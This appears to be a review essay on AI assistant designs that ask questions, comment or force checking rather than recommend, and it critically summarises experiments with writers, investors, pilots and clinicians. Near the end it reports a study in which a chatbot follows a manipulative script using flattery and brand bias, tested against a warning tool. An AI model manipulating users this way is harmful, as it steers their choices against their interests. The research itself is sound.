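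They also summarise two earlier studies with more favourable results. In Wang's study, people writing in a second language used an assistant that only asked questions. They improved more in their use of evidence and counterarguments than people who had feedback from classmates and teachers, but not in how they took a position. This supports questions as a form of feedback, but the study didn't compare them with AI suggestions. Namaziandost and Teng's study comes closer to that comparison. Students who used a questioning AI gained more in critical thinking and argumentation than students who used a generic chatbot or no AI.

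A good conversation improves an essay only if the writer then revises it. Favero and colleagues cite records from more than 14,000 students, about half of whom made no revisions after receiving AI feedback. Designers should therefore count revisions as well as replies. *Critical Inker*, a writing tool from MIT, tries to connect conversation to revision. Once the writer has put a problem into words, its chatbot adds a comment to the text as a reminder to fix it.

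Quoting a writer's own argument and asking how the reason supports the claim is more useful than asking whether the essay has enough evidence. In *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026), four people used a chatbot that does this, while three others saw the errors highlighted with explanations. People in both groups found the tool helpful. Seven people are too few to say which version was better, but one comment shows a weakness of questions. The chatbot asked about something the writer had answered in the next few sentences.

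A question can rest on a mistaken judgement, just as a suggestion can. The model behind *Critical Inker* correctly judged whether one statement supports another in 87 of 100 test pairs. When the model is wrong, the highlighted version shows its reasons, so the writer can reject them. But the chatbot is instructed not to give the answer away, so it may keep steering the writer towards a flaw that doesn't exist. A writer who then changes a sound argument has over-relied on the AI, even though it never told them to change anything.

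Some designs combine questions with suggestions. *Prober.ai* (2026) describes an assistant that questions a student's argument and holds back its suggestions until the student has written a defence. This gives students a chance to find the answer themselves first, and still helps those who can't. A student could type anything to unlock the suggestions, so the assistant would need a way to tell a real defence from a token one.

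Longer prompts don't always give people a stronger sense of ownership. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026) reports an experiment on AI-written stories in which people felt more ownership when the interface made short prompts tedious to submit, which led them to write longer ones. AI suggestions for expanding the prompts made them longer still but didn't increase ownership any further.

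### One weak paragraph, three responses

Suppose a manager at a chain of three hair salons writes this in a report:

"Our new booking system is a success. Since it launched in March, complaints have fallen from 60 a month to 40, so customers clearly prefer it. We should introduce it at our other two branches."

The weak point is the step from fewer complaints to happier customers. An assistant could respond in any of these ways:

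| Form of help | The AI's response | What the manager must do next |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | "You could add that customers like being able to book at any hour." | Decide whether this is true and relevant, then write it in |
| Rewrite | "Since March, our new booking system has transformed the customer experience, cutting monthly complaints from 60 to 40. We should extend this success to our other two branches." | Compare it with the original, check every new claim and look for anything missing |
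| Question | "You say customers prefer the system because complaints fell. What else could have reduced complaints since March?" | Think of other causes, check them and revise the paragraph |

The suggestion is easy to use and may well be true, but the manager has no evidence for it yet. Adding it would give the paragraph another reason for its conclusion without fixing the original flaw.

The rewrite requires the least typing from the manager but the most checking. It reads better than the original, but it makes a stronger claim. The manager wrote that complaints had fallen since the launch, while in the rewrite the system caused the drop. A careful manager will ask whether they can defend "cutting" and "transformed", but they will have to realize without help that something else may have reduced complaints, because the rewrite doesn't mention other possible causes.

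To answer the question, the manager checks the records and finds that the salon took 3,000 bookings a month before the launch and has taken only 2,000 a month since. The complaint rate is unchanged at 2% (60 of 3,000 before, 40 of 2,000 now), but bookings have fallen by a third. The manager now has to find out whether the new system drove people away and write a different paragraph. This might take an afternoon, whereas accepting the rewrite would have taken a minute.

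The comparison favors the question because it is the only one of the three responses that addresses the flaw. A suggestion to check whether bookings had also fallen would have led to the same discovery faster. It would also have helped a manager who didn't know that the number of complaints depends on the number of customers, and who could only have guessed at an answer to the question. A question like "How much do customers value being able to book at any hour?" would have missed the flaw and given the manager the same unsupported idea as the suggestion in the comparison did.

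If the manager had already checked the bookings and just wanted clearer English, the question would waste their time, and a plain rewrite would help most. If they hadn't, the assistant could ask the question first and mention the number of bookings only if the manager didn't think of it.

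## Using questions instead of recommendations in decisions

Many decisions have a right answer, and an assistant that knows it but only asks questions withholds useful information. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a trial by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, an AI that gave answers did more to reduce common errors of judgement than one that asked questions. Smaller studies found more favourable results for questions and comments, but people often took longer with them, and the extra thinking time may explain some of the benefit.

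### Three alternatives to a recommendation

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to offer surgery to a patient with chronic back pain. Most decision-support systems would recommend a treatment. An assistant could do one of these things instead:

| Alternative | What the AI might show |
|---|---|
| Question | "When did the patient have the earlier operation, and on which part of the spine?" |
| Comment on the doctor's own plan | "You ruled out physiotherapy because it failed before, but the patient stopped after three weeks." |
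| Evidence for and against each option | Surgery: the pain has lasted two years, but an earlier operation makes success less likely. Physiotherapy: low risk, but the patient doesn't expect to recover. |

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed the third approach, which he calls *hypothesis-driven support*. According to Koon's *A Beautiful Mind* (2025), Miller objects to systems that "recommend and defend", giving a conclusion and then explaining it, because users spend their effort judging the AI's reasoning and may never develop their own. In Miller's approach, the person proposes possible answers and the AI supplies evidence for and against each. The manager in the outage example might suspect a failed disk, and the AI would list the log entries that fit that explanation and those that don't.

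Evidence can still steer people, because the AI chooses which facts to list. A list with three points for surgery and one against it will look like a recommendation.

A question can bring in information that the system lacks. *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026) added questions to a copy of a system that clinicians already use for back pain. The system's predictions take earlier surgery into account, but an operation 20 years ago may hardly matter. Asking when the surgery took place can give the doctor a reason to correct the prediction.

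Even so, the six spine specialists who tried the system mostly thought the questions wouldn't help them reflect. They already routinely asked about earlier surgery, and they thought the age of a 47-year-old patient mattered little. They saw more use for the questions as reminders at the end of a long day, or for novices who might otherwise just follow the prediction. They thought a good question should fit the case, cover something outside the doctor's routine, come at the right time, and be one the doctor can answer and act on without too much effort. These are opinions from interviews, and the study didn't measure whether the questions changed any decisions.

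Fischer and colleagues also had a language model write questions. A few of the questions mentioned measurements, such as haemoglobin levels, that weren't in the patient data.

### Explanations framed as questions

An assistant can turn an explanation into a question without adding any information. In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI that explains its flu diagnosis by pointing to the patient's headache. As a question, this becomes "If the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the flu?"

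Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested the idea with 204 people, who judged whether statements on socially divisive topics were logically valid. People who saw questions were better at spotting flawed statements than people who had no help or people who saw explanations from an AI that was always correct. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people more eager to check other sources.

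The AI was always correct, so people who saw explanations missed flaws only when they didn't accept its advice. The experiment shows that questions can convey a correct point better than explanations can, but it doesn't show that questions protect people when the AI is wrong.

The gain also concerns flawed statements specifically. Asking "Does it follow?" hints that the conclusion doesn't follow, and a reader who became suspicious of everything would catch more flawed statements but also reject more sound ones. Tests of such an assistant should therefore include plenty of sound arguments.

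Later work has put the idea into tools and guidance. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that flags fallacies in online comments, suggests searches and asks questions about them. Its language model detected fallacies with 84% accuracy on average, so some of its questions will rest on mistakes. Microsoft includes the technique in its design guidance, but its *AI-framed questioning* warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's users.

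*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. Conversations with an AI helped people tell real news from fake at the time but left them worse at it later, without the AI.

An assistant can also respond to a person's reasoning and still give an answer. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had an AI explain how its choice differed from the one a person would probably make. In an experiment with 628 people, this improved their independent decisions more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice, without reducing accuracy. Some of the benefit designers hope to get from questions may therefore come from addressing what the person already thinks.

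### Comments on an investor's own plan

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared comments with recommendations in a simulated investment task. The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, built a portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old who wanted to invest for about ten years. They started with $10,000 and chose from 31 funds. In two later rounds they received another $10,000, read invented economic news and revised the portfolio with help from GPT-4o.

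In one of these rounds, the AI recommended funds to buy or sell. In the other, participants first wrote down what they planned to do and why, and the AI inserted comments into their text. One person was considering two biotechnology funds and planned to buy only one. The AI pointed out that the two had different focuses, so holding both would spread the risk. Each participant used both assistants, in random order, and could ask each for help only once.

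| | Comments on own plan | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Average number of countries added to the portfolio | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Found the AI helpful | 81% | 71% |
| Said it gave them new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Confident in their decision | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 57.0 | 52.5 |

Participants spread their money over slightly more countries and more evenly between them when they got comments, and slightly more evenly between industries when they got recommendations. These differences are small compared with the variation between people, and the researchers didn't test whether they could be due to chance.

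The drop from 86% confident to 43% satisfied suggests the recommendations made people overconfident. But satisfaction depended on how the portfolio performed over two simulated years, and a sensible long-term portfolio can lose money in that time. Reicherts and colleagues also suggest that people felt less responsible for decisions based on recommendations and blamed the AI when those decisions turned out badly.

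The comments fitted participants' own thinking more closely than the recommendations did. People found them easier to check because they concerned ideas they had just worked out, and one participant read the comments carefully but only skimmed the recommendations. The close fit also made the comments less original, and one person wished the AI had been "less stuck in my way of doing things". Others read the comments as confirmation, and one admitted looking for sentences that supported their strategy.

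Timing also affected how participants received the comments. Those who were still unsure of their plan said the comments helped them, while those who had worked it out in detail tended to dismiss criticism. Recommendations didn't have this problem because they came before participants had committed to a plan, but for the same reason some participants felt the AI had done their thinking for them. Overall, 11 people preferred the recommendations and 10 preferred the comments.

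The experiment can't show how much the comments contributed, because participants spent more than eight minutes writing their plans, which made them think through their decisions before they saw anything from the AI. A third round, in which people wrote a plan and got no reply, would have shown whether writing alone was enough. Spending an extra nine minutes is worthwhile for someone choosing a pension, even if the improvement is modest, but impractical for someone making 50 routine decisions a day.

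### Evidence without a recommendation

Benk and Miller tested hypothesis-driven support. They showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words, taken from word puzzles with misleading clues, and asked whether a particular theme was present. Participants did ten practice puzzles with feedback and ten more without it.

One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation from an AI that was 70% accurate, either alone, with an explanation or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence and the AI's uncertainty but saw no recommendation. The groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy, but they needed different amounts of evidence before they said that a theme was present:

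| Group | Evidence threshold, c |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1.16 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | 1.07 |
| Recommendation alone | 0.97 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | 0.95 |
| Recommendation with explanation | 0.82 |

All three groups with recommendations had significantly lower thresholds than the group without AI. The group with evidence alone did not, but its members took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. Over 100 decisions, that is an extra 33 minutes with no clear gain in accuracy.

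Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias", but that description fits only if the original threshold of 1.16 was about right, and 1.16 is very cautious. A threshold of 0 would treat both kinds of error equally, and every group's threshold was far above 0, including those of the groups given recommendations.

Suppose that half the puzzles contain the theme and that people's sensitivity, d′, is 1. In 200 puzzles, someone with a threshold of 1.16 would miss about 75 themes and report about 5 that weren't there, for a total of 80 errors. Someone with a threshold of 0.82 would miss about 63 and wrongly report about 9, for a total of 72 errors. On these assumptions, this shift, which Benk and Miller call a bias, reduces errors by a tenth. With about 58 people per group, a gain of that size could easily have gone unnoticed.

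Whether fewer errors are better depends on how harmful each kind is. When themes are present half the time, a threshold c is the best one if:

harm of a false alarm / harm of a miss = e^(d′ × c)

With d′ at 1, a threshold of 1.16 is right when a false alarm does about 3.2 times as much harm as a miss, and 0.82 is right when it does about 2.3 times as much. Benk and Miller introduce their study with the example of analysts who search digital files for suspects. A false accusation there could do far more than three times the harm of a miss, so any fall in the threshold would be worrying. In cancer screening, a miss is usually worse, so a recommendation that made a cautious doctor more willing to order a second scan would help. A company should therefore work out what threshold it wants before deciding that an assistant has made it worse.

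Thresholds also fell between practice and test in two of the groups given recommendations, the one that saw only a recommendation and the one that also saw an explanation. Benk and Miller compare recommendations to a "moving anchor" that reshapes people's standards as they work. They also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task were better at it but had similar thresholds. The evidence for this is weak, because the participants were ordinary people recruited online, and similar thresholds don't show that recommendations shifted knowledgeable people as much as others.

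In a study by Cabitza and colleagues, cited in Fischer and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy, showing physicians evidence for and against a diagnosis did little to improve their accuracy, though they valued the chance to reflect and felt more confident in their final decisions. More confidence without more accuracy is a drawback if it makes physicians less likely to ask for a second opinion.

An assistant can also help people find evidence and leave the interpretation to them. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a system by Lindvall and colleagues that takes pathologists to the parts of an image most likely to contain a tumour, without showing its estimate of how likely a tumour is. It flags even slightly suspicious areas, so a pathologist who finds nothing in any of them can be fairly sure the rest of the image is clear. This saves a lot of searching, but it encourages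 automation bias, because a pathologist will probably not look for a tumour in the areas the system didn't flag.

### When answers work better than questions

BIT's trial is the main evidence against replacing answers with questions. BIT randomly assigned 3,793 adults in the UK and US to four groups. One group had no AI, and another could choose to chat with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other two had to send the AI at least one message before answering. In one of these, the AI could give its best guess. In the other, it was instructed to ask open questions instead of giving solutions, though it could name common decision-making traps.

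Participants worked through five short problems. BIT measured bias by randomly changing a detail in each and seeing how much the answers changed:

- *Sunk costs.* You have booked a hotel room for a club meeting, and then the library offers a better room for free. Some people had paid the hotel $300 that they couldn't get back, and others only a $30 deposit. Nobody should stay with the hotel because of money that has already gone.
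- *Outcome bias.* You are a taxi driver and take a route on which 11% of drivers arrive late, instead of one on which 15% do. Your passenger either catches the flight or misses it. One bad trip is a poor reason to switch to the worse route.
- *Anchoring.* Are there more or fewer than 100 births a day in the US, or more or fewer than 50,000? How many do you think there are? The question stated that the first number was random. The true figure is about 9,900.
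- *Decoy effect.* A magazine costs $59 online or $125 for print and online together. Some people also saw a print-only subscription for $125, which is plainly worse than the combined one and can make it look like a bargain.
- *Moral judgement.* Is it acceptable to switch a runaway train onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five? Is it acceptable to push a man in front of the train to save the five?

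The table shows how much each change of detail affected people's answers. Figures in brackets don't differ significantly from the group without AI.

| Effect on people's answers | No AI | AI that gave answers | AI that asked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in share staying with the hotel after paying in full | 29 points | 16 points | (24 points) |
| Rise in share choosing the worse route after a missed flight | 32 points | 10 points | (25 points) |
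| Rise in median estimate with the high number | 24,000 births | 2,000 births | (20,000 births) |
| Fall in share choosing the cheap subscription when the decoy appeared | 10 points | 30 points | (17 points) |
| Gap in approval between switching the train and pushing the man | 71 points | (67 points) | 56 points |

The biggest difference is in anchoring. The anchoring index was about 0.48 without AI, 0.39 when the AI asked questions, and 0.04 when it gave answers. This is partly because the problem was factual, so the AI could supply a good figure. Among people who had first seen the number 100, the median estimate was about 600 without AI and about 8,800 when the AI gave answers. When the AI asked questions, the median was about 300, which was further from the truth than the estimate without AI.

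A more specific question might have worked much better. The AI's instructions suggested general prompts, such as asking what people already knew that could help them take the first step. The AI could instead have asked how many people live in the US and how long they live. About 340 million people living for about 80 years implies roughly 4.25 million births a year, or 11,600 a day. That is within a fifth of the right answer, close enough to show that both 100 and 50,000 are far off.

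Questions look even weaker on sunk costs when measured by how many people chose the better room. Among people who had paid for the hotel in full, just over half stayed with it, with or without the questioning AI. Among those who had paid only a deposit, about 30% stayed with the hotel after questions, compared with 23% without AI. The small reduction in bias therefore came from more people in the deposit group making the worse choice. Answers reduced the share staying with the hotel to about 32% of those who had paid in full and 16% of those who had paid a deposit.

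The AI's answers made the decoy effect worse. In BIT's own tests, the AI correctly identified the decoy as a trick to sell the expensive subscription, then recommended that subscription as the most logical choice. A person who followed this advice would have fallen for the trick even after the AI had explained it.

Questions had a significant effect only on the moral judgement problem. BIT suggests that they made people notice the similarities between the two cases and judge them more consistently. Almost all the change came from greater approval of pushing the man, which rose from about 14% to 27%. Whether that is an improvement is debatable. BIT points out that in Kant's ethics the cases differ, because pushing the man uses him as a means to save the others. Someone who rejects the push for that reason is already consistent. The result also shows that an assistant can shift people's moral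 views without telling them what to think.

Uneven dropout seriously weakens the trial. Only 65% of people in the questioning group finished, compared with 70% of those given answers, 83% of those who could choose whether to use the AI and 94% of those without it. The AI took up to ten seconds to reply, and many people evidently got tired of waiting. Those who stayed were on average younger, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-average income than those who left. BIT calculated that, under worst-case assumptions, some of the results could shrink substantially or reverse.

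Dropout is less of a problem when comparing answers with questions, because 70% and 65% are close. Answers have a large advantage for anchoring and outcome bias, but for sunk costs the advantage is about seven percentage points and could be due to chance.

The trial also tested a brief and rather generic form of questioning. People could send one message, read a question and answer the problem without replying. Both groups that had to use the AI took just under ten minutes to finish, so questions apparently didn't make people deliberate longer than answers did. On two further problems without AI, neither group was significantly less biased than people who had worked without it throughout.

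### Questioning over several lessons

Questions may work better when people spend more time on them. In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, Gousopoulos (2026) studied 270 secondary-school students who had to decide how a community should respond to climate change. One group investigated the problem with an AI that asked questions and pressed them for evidence. A second group did the same investigation with printed questions and help from a teacher. A third had ordinary lessons for the same number of hours.

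Before and after the lessons, students completed worksheets that tested seven steps in a decision, from defining the problem to monitoring the results. Scores, which could range from 7 to 28, rose by 6.0 points with the AI, 4.6 points with printed questions and 2.6 points with ordinary lessons. The AI group's advantage over printed questions was 0.69 standard deviations, and it was largest for planning how to carry out and monitor a decision. Unlike a printed question, an AI can follow up on a vague plan, for example by asking who would pay for it.

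Gousopoulos concludes that AI helps most when it asks questions instead of giving answers, but the study did not test an AI that gave answers. Besides asking questions, the AI raised counter-arguments and the interests of people the students had overlooked, and the students had a short lesson on how to check its claims. Students who checked more often improved more (r = 0.52), though they may simply have been more motivated.

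The size of the effect is also open to doubt. Each group consisted of whole classes, so a good teacher or a lively class could account for part of the difference. Across 1,890 pairs of ratings, no student's rating fell on any step, which is surprising because some hand-scored ratings should fall by chance alone. Perhaps the scorers knew which worksheets students had completed after the lessons.

### Pilots and emergency doctors

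In an emergency, nobody has time for a long conversation. Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to support pilots' own reasoning without one. They put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator and gave them a tool for choosing another airport when they couldn't reach their destination. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

1. Basic information about nearby airports, with no AI.
2. Up to three recommended airports once an emergency began.
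3. Continuous hints during the whole flight, such as a highlighted wet runway, but no recommendation.
4. Continuous hints in normal flight, then recommendations in an emergency.

The continuous hints work because pilots routinely keep a backup plan in mind. When a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, at least five of the eight pilots who received only hints used a plan they had already prepared.

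In another scenario, Hamburg airport closed and the AI recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without accounting for the other planes that would also head there. All 24 pilots with AI looked for options of their own, but 11 of the 16 who saw recommendations also considered the airports at the top of the AI's list. Only one of the eight who saw hints alone considered those airports, and did so because they were the nearest.

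Zhang and colleagues found that continuous hints helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and that pilots decided faster when they had both hints and recommendations. Reicherts and colleagues, who include Zhang, add that the hints reduced over-reliance. Each group had only eight pilots, so the comparisons are rough.

An AI recommendation is useful as a check only if the user can't easily change it to match what they already want. Some pilots changed the AI's criteria when it didn't recommend the airport they preferred. Those who got their preferred airport onto the list took this as confirmation, although they had changed the criteria to get that result. One pilot couldn't get the system to recommend his choice, which prompted him to reconsider it.

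Doctors had similar second thoughts in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 35 clinicians to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, an AI summarised the patient's information as it came in. In others, it also gave a recommendation at the end, which was wrong a quarter of the time. The rest had no AI.

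Compared with no AI, the summary and recommendation together raised the odds of a correct decision by 80%. The summary alone raised them by 26%, but that increase could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two kinds of help. Neither kind slowed the clinicians down.

It isn't clear that the recommendations caused the improvement. In about a third of the decisions that were meant to include one, clinicians moved on before it appeared. Final answers that they chose while information was still coming in were right 64% of the time in cases that would end with a recommendation and 55% of the time in cases with only a summary, even though both kinds of case had offered the same help up to that point. Some of that gap arises because the early answers exclude wrong ones that clinicians later changed, but only 16 answers changed from wrong to right after a recommendation appeared.

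Several clinicians stopped to reconsider when the AI disagreed with them. One emergency doctor found this useful even when the AI was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A senior surgeon found it "discomfiting" and complained of second-guessing. Twelve of the 35 clinicians ignored the recommendations, some because they thought such decisions depend on too many factors for an AI to capture.

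Clinicians switched to a wrong answer only twice after seeing a wrong recommendation. The pressure to agree could be stronger in a real hospital, where participants worried they might lose their colleagues' trust or face legal action if they overruled the AI. One junior surgeon said they might be more afraid to go against the AI because they assumed it had been trained on the best standard of care.

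## Making people check an answer before they accept it

An AI assistant can make people stop and think before they accept its answer. It might ask for their own answer first, delay showing its answer, or ask them what could be wrong with it. Researchers call such a step a *cognitive forcing function*. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to catch mistakes in a diagnosis.

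In the best-known experiment with an AI, making people check its answers before accepting them led them to accept fewer wrong answers but didn't make them more accurate overall. Later experiments have found unclear benefits or none. Making answers easier to check looks more promising, though most of the evidence for that comes from one artificial task.

### The first test with an AI

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers pictures of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to swap, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The researchers compared six designs, and each participant used up to two of them:

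- *No AI.* Participants saw only the picture.
- *Explanation.* The suggestion appeared at once, with a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised and figures for each possible replacement.
- *Explanation with uncertainty.* This version added the AI's confidence when it was unsure.
- *On demand.* Participants saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- *Answer first.* Participants made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
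- *Wait.* A message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

The last three designs are the forcing functions. They didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show which is best. The table combines these three into one group and the two designs that showed the answer immediately into another.

| | No AI | Answer shown at once | Forcing function |
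|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrate, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best possible swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, showing its answer immediately cut accuracy by 41 points compared with having no AI. The forcing functions reduced that loss by 19 points.

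The forcing functions hardly changed accuracy across all the meals, though. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so a 19-point gain on those meals should have added nearly five points overall, but the actual difference was one point. This implies that when the AI was right, people with a forcing function were right less often than people without one, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. Collins noticed the same trade-off in the student-prediction experiments.

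On those figures, a forcing function improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, it would lower accuracy by almost four points. The estimate is rough. It counts both kinds of error as equally harmful, and people might treat a more accurate AI differently.

The AI's mistakes were also unusually hard to see. Each one came from failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. As with omissions in a draft, the explanation contained nothing false, so participants had to notice that something on the plate was missing from the AI's list.

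People's dislike of the forcing functions was milder than summaries of the experiment often suggest. Participants rated these designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but didn't find the task harder. Their average trust and liking were slightly lower, though this could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is a correlation: people handled the AI's mistakes best with the designs they liked and trusted less. A company that chose a design by asking users which they preferred could therefore pick one that leaves them more exposed to errors.

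Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thought, and concluded that the forcing functions mainly helped those who scored high. When the AI was wrong, high scorers' rate of making the best swap rose from 2% to 11%, while low scorers' rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But on the simpler task of finding the main source of carbohydrate, the two groups gained almost equally, by 21 and 17 points. The results are weak evidence that forcing functions widen the gap between high and low scorers, but they are a good reason to check whether a forcing function helps everyone.

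### Asking for the person's answer first

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's suggestion seems the most direct protection against anchoring, because a figure they haven't seen can't influence them. It also fits Strack and Mussweiler's explanation, in which an anchor affects what people recall. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation only after deciding for themselves.

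The clinical evidence is less encouraging. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment with X-rays of dogs, radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion were four percentage points more accurate than those who didn't when the AI was wrong, and two points less accurate when it was right. At those rates, answering first would improve accuracy overall only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of the findings, and few hospitals would install an AI that failed so often. The experiment had only 19 radiologists, though, so the true threshold could be very different.

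Attempts to improve doctors' thinking without changing their tools have also had mixed results. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of eye doctors' views on measures against anchoring, cites a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues whose title refers to the "ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies" in diagnosis. That trial taught medical students strategies to use on their own, rather than giving them an interface that made them stop.

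*Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment, now under way, that could help separate the effect of who answers first from other influences. People make repeated forecasts in a task inspired by aviation. The experiment varies whether the person or the AI answers first and, for each order, whether people see warnings about the AI's accuracy. Suffel expects the order to determine which answer acts as the anchor, and the warnings to change how well people think the AI performs. The paper has no results yet.

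Until there is better evidence, the case for asking people to answer first depends partly on its other benefits to the company. In the outage example, the manager who has to enter "six hours" before seeing the AI's estimate of two will at least notice the disagreement. The company can also keep the first answers and see where its staff and the AI differ. However, people have to do the whole task themselves every time. If they are in a hurry, they may enter any figure just to see the AI's answer, and then answering first doesn't protect them from over-reliance.

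### Delaying the answer or showing it on request

A delay gives people time to form their own view but doesn't require them to. Buçinca and colleagues expected participants to come up with an answer during the 30-second wait and then use the AI's explanation to test it, but people can spend that time looking at something else. In their experiment with time limits, Rastogi and colleagues found only weak evidence that extra seconds help. Many of BIT's participants gave up when a chatbot took up to ten seconds to reply. A 30-second delay adds 50 minutes over 100 decisions.

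Showing the AI's answer only on request is much less burdensome. It may also help because people sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for. But a button that reveals the answer does little if people press it nearly every time, as unpaid participants did in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strictest steps only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. If an AI marks ten of every 100 answers as uncertain and only those are delayed, the total delay falls from 50 minutes to five. This works only as well as the AI's confidence predicts whether its answers are right. A wrong answer given with high confidence would appear at once, and people might check it even less than before because they had come to associate the delay with doubtful cases.

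### Asking for a reason or an alternative

A stricter design requires people to comment on the AI's answer before they can accept it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI-assisted writing. Many assistants now show a plan before they produce a long document, and a mistake in the plan can spoil the whole document.

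The 214 participants, from the UK and US, reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. In three tasks, the researchers had planted an error in the plan and carried it through to the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps. Participants first rated how ready the work was, then completed their group's forcing function, if it had one, and wrote feedback for the AI. The researchers counted feedback as accurate if the participant identified the planted error or correctly found nothing wrong.

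| Group | What participants did before giving feedback | People in final group | Accuracy in the paper's statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forcing function | Clicked "Proceed" | 60 | 52% |
| Assumptions | Chose a step in the plan and said what the AI had assumed | 45 | 33% |
| What if | Chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed | 50 | 58% |
| Both | Answered the assumptions question, then the what-if question | 59 | 42% |

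The paper concludes that asking about assumptions worked best, although the last column suggests the opposite. In the main text's simpler analysis, the assumptions group had the highest accuracy and the lowest over-reliance, but it did significantly better than only the what-if group, not people with no forcing function. In the appendix's model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group ranks last.

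The researchers may have mistakenly set the model to predict inaccurate feedback. The model also shows higher accuracy on the tasks with planted errors, while the main text reports lower accuracy on them. If the labels are reversed, the assumptions group gave wrong feedback 33% of the time, compared with 52% for people with no forcing function, and the question about assumptions looks useful. The paper describes its two analyses as consistent and doesn't mention a reversal, so a designer shouldn't rely on either reading until the researchers clear this up.

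Uneven dropout is a further problem. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in turn, so the groups should have started at about the same size. They attribute the differences in final size to dropout. The assumptions group ended with 15 fewer people than the group with no forcing function. If the least patient people left, the rest would have given better feedback even if the question had no effect.

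The experiment's groups reported similar mental effort overall. People who answered both questions found them more helpful than people who answered either one alone, but they weren't significantly more accurate. In separate interviews, 12 people tried each question on its own and the version with no forcing function, and half preferred the question about assumptions. One of them had skimmed the draft without knowing how to start checking it. The question prompted them to return to a step in the plan, where they realised that the AI was assuming it had information that wasn't in the source. Another interviewee found that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

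Forcing functions have also failed where mistakes could be serious. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with help from a biased AI. None of the three forcing functions tested reduced the influence of the AI's bias, and they failed most markedly among people with a low need for cognition.

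Changing what the AI displayed worked better in a similar setting. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI instead described a feature of the case and left the choice to them, their decisions remained unbiased. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the second suggests that removing the recommendation can keep people from adopting an AI's bias, while adding a step before they accept it may not.

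Making people reply to a warning may also not improve it if it is already effective. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser tool in which a cartoon dog watches a conversation with a chatbot and warns the user about manipulation, such as flattery or a bias towards one brand. They had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a manipulative script. Without the tool, participants went along with 71.7% of the choices the chatbot steered them towards. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the others.

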